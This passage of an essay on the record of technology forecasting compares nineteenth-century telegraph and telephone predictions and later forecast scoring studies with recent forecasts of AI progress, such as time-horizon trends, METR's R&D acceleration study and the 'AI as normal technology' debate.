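A more serious difficulty with Pool's explanation is that his best forecasters could act on their forecasts. Theodore Vail expected a national telephone system and later ran the company that built it, so it is hard to tell his foresight from his influence. Clemson University's *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, lecture notes based partly on the work of the historian David Nye, makes the general point that people who convince others that something will happen may thereby cause it.

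AT&T wrongly predicted that the picture telephone would succeed, even though it had the knowledge, a plan and the power to carry it out. In the 1960s and 1970s it expected picture telephones to be the next great success, and it could sell them through its monopoly on American telephone service. Customers disliked the extra charge and worried about their privacy. According to the Clemson notes, AT&T concluded in 2001 that people had not wanted to be seen on the telephone. Video calls became common later, when people could make them on computers they already owned.

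So Vail's power can't be the whole reason his forecast came true. Enough people also had to want ordinary telephones at the price. The picture telephone also counts against Pool's explanation, since AT&T had both things he thought made a good forecaster.

### Under half

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, George Wise (1976) took a wider sample than Pool, comparing Americans' predictions about technology in general, and about its effects, with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

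Getting fewer than half of the predictions right may not be a poor result. Pool imagined an analyst who gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should predict the third outcome, because it is the most likely, but should also expect to be wrong, because the chance that one of the other two happens is 0.6. If the analyst makes a hundred such predictions and the probabilities are sound, about forty will come true. Nobody could have done better with the same information. A score of 40 per cent is bad only if the questions were easier than that, and a count of correct predictions doesn't show how easy they were.

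Wise's finding about expertise seems to contradict Pool, but both may be right, because Wise asked about technical expertise, whereas Pool credited technical knowledge combined with a plan to sell something. Western Union's electricians knew more about telephones than Hubbard did, but their knowledge did little to help Orton. Alternatively, experts may attempt harder predictions. An engineer who names the distance at which speech will fail, as Preece did, is easier to prove wrong than a journalist who writes that people will some day talk across oceans.

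The finding about effects best matches the nineteenth-century record. Engineers laid a working cable across the Atlantic, but it did not bring the peace that banquet speakers had promised. Wise found the same gap between technical success and promised effects in later predictions about other inventions, which suggests that it was not peculiar to the cable, even though the cable attracted unusually extravagant speeches.

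Pool was more comfortable predicting technology than its effects. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) relays the historian Jill Lepore's criticism of a forecast he made in 1968 about the year 2018. Pool correctly predicted that a researcher would by then have the technical means to combine different kinds of personal records. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so, but declined to answer because it was "not the place to speculate" about how society would balance knowledge against privacy. Lepore thinks the refusal to consider this second question was the real failure of forecasts like his. Scoring only what people asserted would not count that refusal against him.

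### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Most of the predictions in this history are scattered remarks, so somebody had to decide which ones to collect. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a professional futurist, and Anthony Wiener spared later scholars that decision. In *The Year 2000* (1967), they published a numbered list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) scored all of them in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

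Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. Eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A truly remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Hasn't happened yet, but might |
| 4 | Wrong |
| 5 | What were they thinking? |

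Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the general use of computers in business, and television broadcasts sent from satellites directly to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, while every other field scored below about 50 per cent. Albright attributes the difference to steady progress in the technologies behind computing and communication, which had been getting more capable and cheaper for some time by 1967 and continued to do so. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. Forecasters in most other fields had no comparable trend to follow.

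The telephone forecasters of 1877 had no such trend either. Telegrams became steadily cheaper after 1867, but American families still didn't send many, so the falling price was a poor guide to who would use the telegraph. Most of the successful items on Kahn and Wiener's list concern what equipment would do or where people would install it. If Wise's result holds for their period, a list of the social effects of computers would have scored well below 80 per cent.

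Muehlhauser adds that nobody can say how impressive these scores are without a baseline, such as the score an ordinary informed person or a simple rule would have achieved. No one in 1967 asked a panel of experts how likely each item was. Large businesses were already buying computers, so the prediction that computers would be everywhere in business by 2000 may have seemed obvious. Even a crude rule can be hard to beat. According to the Clemson notes, a Harvard professor in the 1970s outdid the US weather bureau by forecasting each day that the weather would be the same as the day before.

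Kahn and Wiener were much too confident, though, and we can tell this without a baseline. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. That may only mean they thought most of the items had a good chance, but Muehlhauser checked it against their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which puts the highest probability at five to one on, or about 83 per cent. The first hundred were supposed to be likelier, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than an 83 per cent chance, but only about 45 per cent came true.

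Hardly any nineteenth-century observers gave probabilities for their predictions. Bennett and Ayrton did not, so this kind of check is impossible for them. Briggs and Maverick came closest to giving one when they called continued hostility between nations "impossible" in 1858.

### Did the telegraph foreshadow the internet?

Pool, Wise and Albright asked whether predictions were right. Other scholars have argued about what the predictions are evidence of.

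In *The Victorian Internet* (1998), the journalist Tom Standage presents the telegraph as the internet's forerunner, both in how people used it and in the hopes and fears it aroused. Many examples support him. Long before email, traders sent secret price signals through the official optical telegraph, dentists advertised by telegram, operators fell in love by wire, and editors promised world peace. The parallel extends to the telephone, since Elon University finds that the themes in Pool's book "mirror nearly precisely" what people later predicted about the internet. If the same expectations recur whenever messages become faster, the early observers may have noticed something true about fast messages.

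James Carey, Carolyn Marvin and David Nye think such predictions mainly reveal the concerns of the people who made them. Carey and John Quirk argue in "The History of the Future", a chapter of Carey's *Communication as Culture* (1989), that politicians and writers have long used promises of a splendid technological future to make people more patient with the present. One of their examples is the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, where Bell showed his telephone. President Grant opened it by starting a giant steam engine and assured visitors that America would soon rival older nations in science, law and the arts. The country was three years into a depression, and federal troops were soon sent to the South to control political violence.

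A later example shows how closely a forecast can follow its author's politics. In 1930 the Earl of Birkenhead, a British Conservative, predicted that by 2030 citizens would listen to broadcast debates and then vote at once through devices in the telephone exchanges. He thought this would revive the democracy of ancient Greece, except that expert specialists would probably do the governing. He also predicted that India would remain under British influence and that gentlemen would still hunt with hounds.

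In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), Marvin treats the late nineteenth-century electrical press's stories about the telephone as arguments over who was allowed to speak to whom. A warning that an unsuitable man might court a daughter over the wire is good evidence of what fathers worried about, though a poor forecast. Nye regards predictions as stories people tell to persuade. According to the Clemson notes, he distinguishes three activities: inventors and utopian writers predict fundamentally new devices over the long term, engineers and entrepreneurs forecast improvements to existing technology within about ten years, and designers and marketers project new models less than three years ahead. His doubts about foresight apply mostly to predictions of fundamentally new devices.

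The same hopes keep recurring, but this doesn't settle the argument, because both sides can cite it as evidence. According to Elon University, the Smithsonian curator Steven Lubar told a newspaper in 1994 that Americans always believe new technology "will either save us or spoil us". He took this as evidence about Americans, but Standage could take the same pattern as a sign that one network resembles another.

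Carey and Quirk show that people attached these hopes even to inventions that were nothing like the telegraph. In 1937 an American editor, Paul Hutchinson, called the government's hydroelectric dams in the Tennessee Valley a "Revolution by Electricity" that would scatter industry among villages and do away with politics. The critic Lewis Mumford had expected hydroelectric power to clear the smoke and spread population and wealth evenly across the land. A dam doesn't carry messages, so the hopes for it can't have come from a likeness to the internet. Carey therefore has the better explanation for forecasts of an invention's effects.

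He is much less helpful on forecasts of how the technology would function. Victorian hopes for the empire may explain why *The Times* wrote about hearts beating in a single pulse, but they don't explain why Thomson expected nearly three words a minute and Whitehouse expected seven. One has to study the cable to learn who was closer. The concerns of 1878 don't explain why Bell's central office worked, either. Carey and Quirk write that the future as something predictable "never appears", which is too sweeping, since Bell's forecast of the telephone exchange came true.

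Standage's comparison is also stronger for things people did, such as fraud and coded messages, than for broad themes, because a prediction like "It will make the world smaller" fits the telegraph, the steamship and the aeroplane equally well. Claude Fischer, whom Rayman quotes, concluded that Americans used the telephone "to more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life". If he is right, the expected revolutions may resemble each other partly because they didn't happen, so people could expect them again from the next invention.

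### Collections, dates and judges

A collection of famous predictions is almost useless for estimating how often people are right. American Heritage draws several of its examples from *The Experts Speak*, a compendium of expert mistakes whose editors left out the predictions that came true. Bowler, in *A History of the Future*, suspects that readers enjoy seeing how wrong earlier forecasters were. This may be why people repeat some errors without attributing them to anyone. Prusak (2013), in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, describes a widespread belief in the early twentieth century that war would end once kings and presidents could telephone each other, but he doesn't name anyone who held it.

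Selection can also make past forecasters look prescient. Rayman lists writers who thought the telephone would give a repressive government a line into every home, and others who thought it would let people criticise the government more freely. Because both forecasts were published, a later historian can find someone who predicted the outcome, whichever it was. The software engineer Dan Luu had a related problem when he compared futurists' records. Every futurist he took from an independent list had done badly, so he added people he remembered as having done well. He found that they knew their subjects deeply, which supports Pool more than Wise. But Luu admits that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison.

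Even when a forecaster gives a date, whether the prediction counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. In 1912 the American writer S. C. Gilfillan predicted that talking pictures, or an "electric vision apparatus with telephone", would let millions of people see and hear the same performance, and would become cheap enough for every home. He called it "the home theatre of 1930". In 1930 hardly any home had one, and most American households got a television only in the 1950s. Gilfillan was right by the rule Wise used in 1976, which accepted predictions that had come true by then or were on the way, but not by Albright's, which required the innovation to arrive in the period that Kahn and Wiener had named.

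Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too imprecise to judge. When the wording is loose, judges tend to fill it in with what they know happened. Luu gives the example of the architect Buckminster Fuller, who said that the world would adopt a realistic accounting of wealth, based on energy. Admirers now credit him with predicting Bitcoin because computers use energy to produce it, but nothing else Fuller said about his system describes Bitcoin.

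Independent judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. Albright's eight differed widely in how many forecasts they accepted, and they disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The result also depends on how a scholar combines their ratings. Suppose five of the eight give a forecast a 1 and three give it a 4. The average is (5 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 8 = 2.125, so the forecast fails, although most of the judges thought it remarkable. The median is 1, so the forecast would pass easily if the rule used that instead. Muehlhauser doubts that using the average changed Albright's overall result much.

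Scores differ most because some scorers are more generous than others. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports Paul Crabtree's finding that about 80 per cent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were "at least partly" right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86 per cent accuracy for 147 of his own predictions, counting 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct. Luu checked a list cited by an admirer who had repeated Kurzweil's claim, and got 7 per cent.

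### One forecast, six verdicts

In *The Silent Revolution* (1852), Michael Angelo Garvey predicted what steam and electricity would do for mankind. Carey and Quirk quote his forecast that in some "future period" there would be "a perfect network of electric filaments", which would "consolidate and harmonize the social union of mankind". He compared the network to a nervous system.

The comparison with nerves is a metaphor, so it doesn't count. That leaves a forecast of function, that electric wires would connect mankind, and a forecast of effect, that the connection would bring harmony. ("Perfect" is too vague to score, and the table ignores it.)

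| Scoring rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Right if any part came true, as in Crabtree's score for Wells | Right, because the network exists |
| Right only if every part came true | Wrong, because harmony didn't follow |
| One mark for each separate forecast | One out of two |
| Right only if it came true by the author's deadline | No score, because Garvey gave no deadline |
| Credit only for what informed people of the time would have doubted | Very little, because telegraph lines were already spreading and a cable joined England to France |
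| Successful if it led to better decisions | Unknown |

The last rule comes from the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), whose committee argued that forecasts exist to help people make decisions, so they don't strictly need to be accurate. The rule suits Bell's forecast, in which he urged investors to build their first lines so that the lines could later be joined into a larger system. That advice would have been useful even if the larger system had arrived late. The rule suits Garvey's forecast less well. Carey and Quirk think he wanted his readers to stay loyal to the government and avoid noisy agitation for reform, so whether his forecast led to better decisions depends on what one thinks of the reforms.

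Marking the two forecasts separately is the best of these rules, because the correct one then can't hide the wrong one. Garvey still gets a full mark for the easy half, so a scorer should also note what people already knew in 1852. The choice of rule matters even more for a long list. A hundred statements like Garvey's would score 100 per cent by the first rule and zero by the second, so Crabtree's 80 per cent for Wells and Wise's "less than half" don't show that Wells was the better forecaster.

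## What the record implies for extrapolating present AI systems

Some of what people now expect of AI resembles Garvey's hope that electric wires would harmonise mankind. In 2023, Anderson, a researcher at the Université de Lorraine, compared public hopes and fears about the telegraph and AI and asked what had come of them. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, asked how far the Atlantic cable was ahead of the previous trend.

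### Hopes and fears, counted

Anderson gathered opinions about the telegraph from books, newspapers and regulations of the period, and opinions about AI from surveys, popular articles and 562 pages of comments that people and organisations sent to the European Commission about its draft guidelines for trustworthy AI. Anderson searched the comments by hand for chosen words, checked in context whether each expressed a hope or a fear, and counted each word only once per comment. Anderson excluded comments that gave an academic affiliation in order to focus on what the general public thought.

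| Fear | Comments | Hope | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 98 | Economic benefits | 17 |
| Too little regulation | 62 | Help with the climate | 12 |
| Damage to democracy | 45 | Better human lives | 11 |
| Lost jobs | 23 | Peace | 6 |
| Worse working conditions | 21 | The public good | 6 |
| Human-level AI taking control | 18 | | |

Nine other fears, including monopoly and military use, each appeared in 13 comments or fewer. Only six comments expressed hope for peace, once the most famous hope for the telegraph.

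Anderson then rated the results the public got from each hope or fear as few, mixed or significant. Only the hope of economic benefit was rated significant, and it was for both technologies. Hopes of peace and fears of monopoly produced few results for either technology, and no fear produced more than mixed results. Anderson concludes that people achieve more by building useful things with a technology than by trying to prohibit harmful ones.

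The ratings only weakly support this conclusion. Anderson sets aside the hopes of peace and utopia, which failed for both technologies, as "passive". This comes close to sorting hopes by whether they succeeded. Prohibitions that work also leave little to record. Anderson notes this but treats it as a reason to avoid prohibitions, when it is a gap in the evidence. Complaints about high prices, which Anderson counts among the fears, helped get British telegraphs nationalised, after which people sent far more telegrams.

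The word counts have weaknesses too. Companies, churches and unions that answer a consultation aren't typical members of the public, and some of their words came from the draft guidelines, as Anderson acknowledges. Anderson also searched for fifteen fears but only five hopes, so the totals exaggerate how fearful people were. In 2023 it was early to judge what would come of AI. Anderson thought technical limits on its progress were becoming apparent, but it advanced rapidly in 2025 and 2026.

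### A jump of two thousand years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures an abrupt advance by extending the earlier trend until it reaches the new speed, then counting how many years early the advance came. By this measure, the 1858 cable came 2,085 years early, and the 1866 cable came 1,335 years early compared with a revised trend. AI Impacts took its speeds from online sources and didn't check them thoroughly.

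The size of such a jump depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Suppose ships carry messages at 10 knots and gain one knot every ten years (these figures are invented). A cable that carries a message at 210 knots is 2,000 years ahead of that trend. If ships instead double their speed every fifty years, the cable is about 220 years ahead.

The result also depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts chose a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calculates that a ship would have beaten the first cable for anything longer than about 1,400 words. This calculation bases the cable's speed on the commonly cited sixteen hours for the Queen's greeting, much of which the operators spent on interruptions. At one word a minute, the ship would win only above about 13,000 words. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts,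 2020) uses another measure, the amount of information a line carries multiplied by the distance, and finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015, though AI Impacts says the study contains uncorrected errors.

The cable caused such a large jump in the speed of transatlantic messages because earlier progress in telegraphy had only affected messages sent over land. Land telegraphs had been carrying messages almost instantly since the late 1830s, but they couldn't speed up Atlantic crossings until somebody could lay 2,000 miles of insulated wire under the sea. Grace finds the same pattern in the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, since aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before any could fly that far. Someone who extrapolated steamship speeds would never have predicted the cable, while Cyrus Field got the idea from an existing telegraph project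 and a globe. Similarly, AI systems can improve for years without the improvement showing up on a test that they all fail, until one of them passes.

### Mathematics and profits

Forecasters of the telegraph and telephone predicted the equipment's capabilities more accurately than its effects on society, and Wise found the same for later inventions. Recent AI forecasts show a similar difference. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the account's technical forecasts proved accurate, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't.

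Predicting what a technology will be able to do may be easier than predicting its effects, but it still isn't easy. In July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent on the newly released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Within about a year, the best scores had risen several-fold. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress.

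Anderson cites a 2020 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which half the companies had already adopted AI in some form, nearly five years before the best system could solve one in twenty of these problems. Few companies make money from research mathematics, so test scores like these are a poor guide to how many companies will adopt AI or how much they will profit from it.

The main objection to applying this pattern to AI is that function and effect were easier to separate in the telegraph. It carried words, and people decided what to do about them, so Bismarck could use a telegram to start the kind of war that, according to Wilson's lecture, the telegraph was meant to prevent. An AI agent can carry out some of the decisions itself. If it can write and test software unaided, a forecast that programmers will spend less time writing code is little more than a forecast of function. But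 whether their employer then dismisses them or starts more projects is still a question about people, and the old forecasters' poor record on such questions is a good reason for caution.

### The other invention

Crookes and Ayrton left the telephone exchange out of their wireless forecasts, and nobody seems to have proposed connecting Babbage's engine to a telegraph. People extrapolated from the system they had and missed what it would become when combined with another. Similarly, a forecast based on chatbots alone may miss what happens when developers connect them to other systems.

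The missed opportunities look more obvious in hindsight than they were, partly because historians remember the combinations that changed the world and forget the ones that led nowhere. The telephone seemed well suited to broadcasting theatre performances, for example, but the Paris service that did this remained small.

AI forecasters have also foreseen some combinations. According to Nardo, Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that wrote notes to themselves as they reasoned, then agents working in organised groups. In March 2025 Todd expected four methods to keep working together through 2028: training models on more data, training them with rewards, giving them more computing time for each answer, and adding software that lets them carry out long tasks. Todd reports that all four have kept working so far.

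The parts that Kokotajlo and Todd combined were mostly software, so a researcher could try a new combination within days. The Victorians lacked this advantage, since nobody could connect a telegraph to an engine that Babbage never finished. Forecasters are probably more likely to miss combinations of AI with things that take longer to build or change, such as factories, laboratory equipment or laws. They can't tell from this alone which way to correct a forecast, because a missed combination can make the forecast too modest or create an obstacle that it didn't allow for.

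### Task lengths and trend lines

Preece's rule for telephone lines was wrong because it left out inductance. Thomson's law for cables was right, but his first forecast for the Atlantic was too low because he started from a badly measured speed. AI forecasters can likewise leave out a factor that matters or start from a bad measurement.

Their best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives a system software tasks that take skilled people anything from minutes to many hours. The system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is:

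H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

For a system that starts at one hour, this gives:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 185 days | 3.9 hours | 15 hours |
| 135 days | 6.5 hours | 42 hours |

Two people who agree about the present and disagree only about the doubling time are therefore nearly four times apart within two years.

Even a good estimate of the trend doesn't determine when AI will reach a particular ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, wanted to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate from how much AI was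 speeding up the companies' programmers.

The group had also made dated predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The best score on one programming test was 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, while *AI 2027* had predicted 85 per cent. Time horizons, measured at a stricter 80 per cent success rate, grew slightly faster than a central projection from the group's model, but a third slower than the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

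By November the forecasts were too low instead of too high. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic far more than the group's latest model, then less than three months old, had predicted. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4 per cent.

Trend lines have still done better than most of the alternatives. Nardo credits the successful forecasters with taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. When forecasts based on trends have been wrong recently, they have often been too low. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 448*, reports that the researcher Ajeya Cotra made predictions about AI programmers in January 2026 and by March found them "much too conservative". People can also find the mistakes in a numerical forecast quickly. American engineers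 refuted Preece by talking over a longer line, whereas no test could settle the bishop's prediction that the telegraph would work "incalculable change".

Thomson, however, derived his law from the physics of charge and resistance, so he had reason to expect it to hold for a cable nobody had built. The doubling of time horizons is only a pattern in past results, which makes it more like Morse's inference about small batteries. That inference was wrong, but long lines worked anyway once engineers added relays. The AI trend could similarly continue if researchers keep finding new methods as the old ones run out, but a curve fitted to past results can't guarantee that they will. The measurements are also becoming less certain, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges.

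### People with something to sell

Pool thought the best telephone forecasters combined technical knowledge with a business plan. The people who run AI companies have both, and Todd finds that they predicted AI progress well. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have predicted progress quite well.

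This may reflect the period more than the forecasters. Progress was fast during the eighteen months that Todd scored, so anyone who always expects fast progress would have done well. AI's first builders were just as close to the technology and did much worse. Herbert Simon, one of them, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years later.

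Builders also gain from optimism about their technology. The Atlantic Telegraph Company promised returns of more than 40 per cent in its prospectus, and Hubbard needed investors to believe in telephones. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, a prediction that can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6 per cent, under a stricter definition than Anthropic's own, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. A sales pitch can also be right. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that in a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

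Outsiders also lack much of the best evidence, because companies hold it. In 1858 Whitehouse sent the cable company's directors tapes made with Thomson's instrument, which led them to believe that his own relays worked. METR had much better access than the directors when it studied Anthropic, and Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers can see that evidence is missing, as the cable directors could not, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

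### Which past cases count?

All four lessons assume that telegraphs and telephones belong in AI's reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, broadly agree. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026).

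*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. By this account, most of what generative AI has produced so far is invention. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan adds that there is a large gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

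One cause of the gap is poor reliability. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

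The telephone fits this account well. More than twenty years after Coy's exchange opened, the United States had only 18 lines for every thousand people. Some of the delay came from having to install poles, copper and switchboards, whereas AI spreads over networks that people already have. Habits also contributed, such as the telephone companies' long campaign against idle gossip, and the habits of companies adopting AI could cause similar delays.

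The view that AI is a normal technology is hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call it a worldview and say that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. Interest in their essay rose after some people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood the essay, since one product shouldn't change anyone's view that much. This is fair, but it also means that one impressive product wouldn't count against their view.

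The AI Futures Project thinks the comparison with earlier technologies fails because AI can speed up its own development. Telegraph companies used their own wires to run their business, but people designed every improvement to the telegraph. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is different. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

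*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. That is close to the 1.74 (2^0.8) expected from 80 per cent of a doubling if the causes multiply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Their various methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

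These dates depend on an uncertain measurement. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but not the forecast. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, which Tadepalli points out doesn't show the resulting systems will excel at everything else. They may need data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training.

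Both sides could be right for some years, because they are mostly describing different places. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how AI spreads through the economy, where each company has to decide to use it. The AI Futures Project describes a few laboratories that use their own inventions and don't have to persuade a customer first. Slow adoption by businesses would therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would be only weak evidence against rapid progress inside the laboratories. The two views conflict over what would happen if AI could do all office work. Such systems could take over much of the work of adapting a business to AI, but managers, regulators and customers might still take years to trust them. The telephone's history offers some evidence about trust and habit, but the comparison is limited because the telephone could not do its customers' jobs.

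Instead of choosing between these comparisons, a forecaster could count how often technologies of any kind jump ahead. Grace's group found ten clear jumps of at least a century's progress across 37 trends. But AI Impacts (2015) chose trends where it expected jumps, so the result is at best a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. These counts suggest that abrupt progress is neither normal nor very rare, which is consistent with the views of both Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project.

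### Three deadlines

None of this says when anything will happen, and the nineteenth-century forecasters can't help much because they rarely gave dates. Nine people, from Ronalds to Ayrton, made the earliest known predictions of what later networks would do, and only Bellamy tied a serious forecast to a year, 2000. (Odoevsky's 4338 is the setting of an unfinished novel.)

In November 1856 the Atlantic Telegraph Company promised a working cable by the following summer, but a lasting one opened nine years late. In 1898 Mee expected the telephone to be indispensable to English social life before the new century began, but broadcasting took more than twenty years longer. Bellamy correctly predicted music at home, which arrived decades before his deadline, but the nation without private industry that he also predicted never came about.

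Three forecasts are far too few to test calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen, and checking this takes many forecasts with both dates and probabilities. Someone tossing a coin would get all three yes-or-no questions right one time in eight. Measuring how long the undated predictions took to come true doesn't solve the problem either. The first calls across the continent came 37 years after Bell's letter, and the cellular telephone came 91 years after Crookes's article. But an average of such waits would leave out the predictions that never came true, so it would understate how long predictions take.

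Past forecasts of AI itself are more useful, because more of them had dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin to improve themselves explosively in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these and many other early forecasts, along with a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. In the survey, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later than that. The first two groups expected such machines by 2022 at the latest, but none existed by then.

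Even so, the evidence doesn't show that AI forecasters are always too early. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups of people, who may have shared the same errors. Some famous examples of overconfidence are also doubtful. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got much else wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave a much wider range of "five to 500 years".

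Current forecasts are much easier to check, but they change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the project published its model. On 1 January 2028 anyone will be able to check whether AI beats top experts at virtually everything, but that single outcome won't show whether 35 per cent or 65 per cent was the better estimate of its probability.
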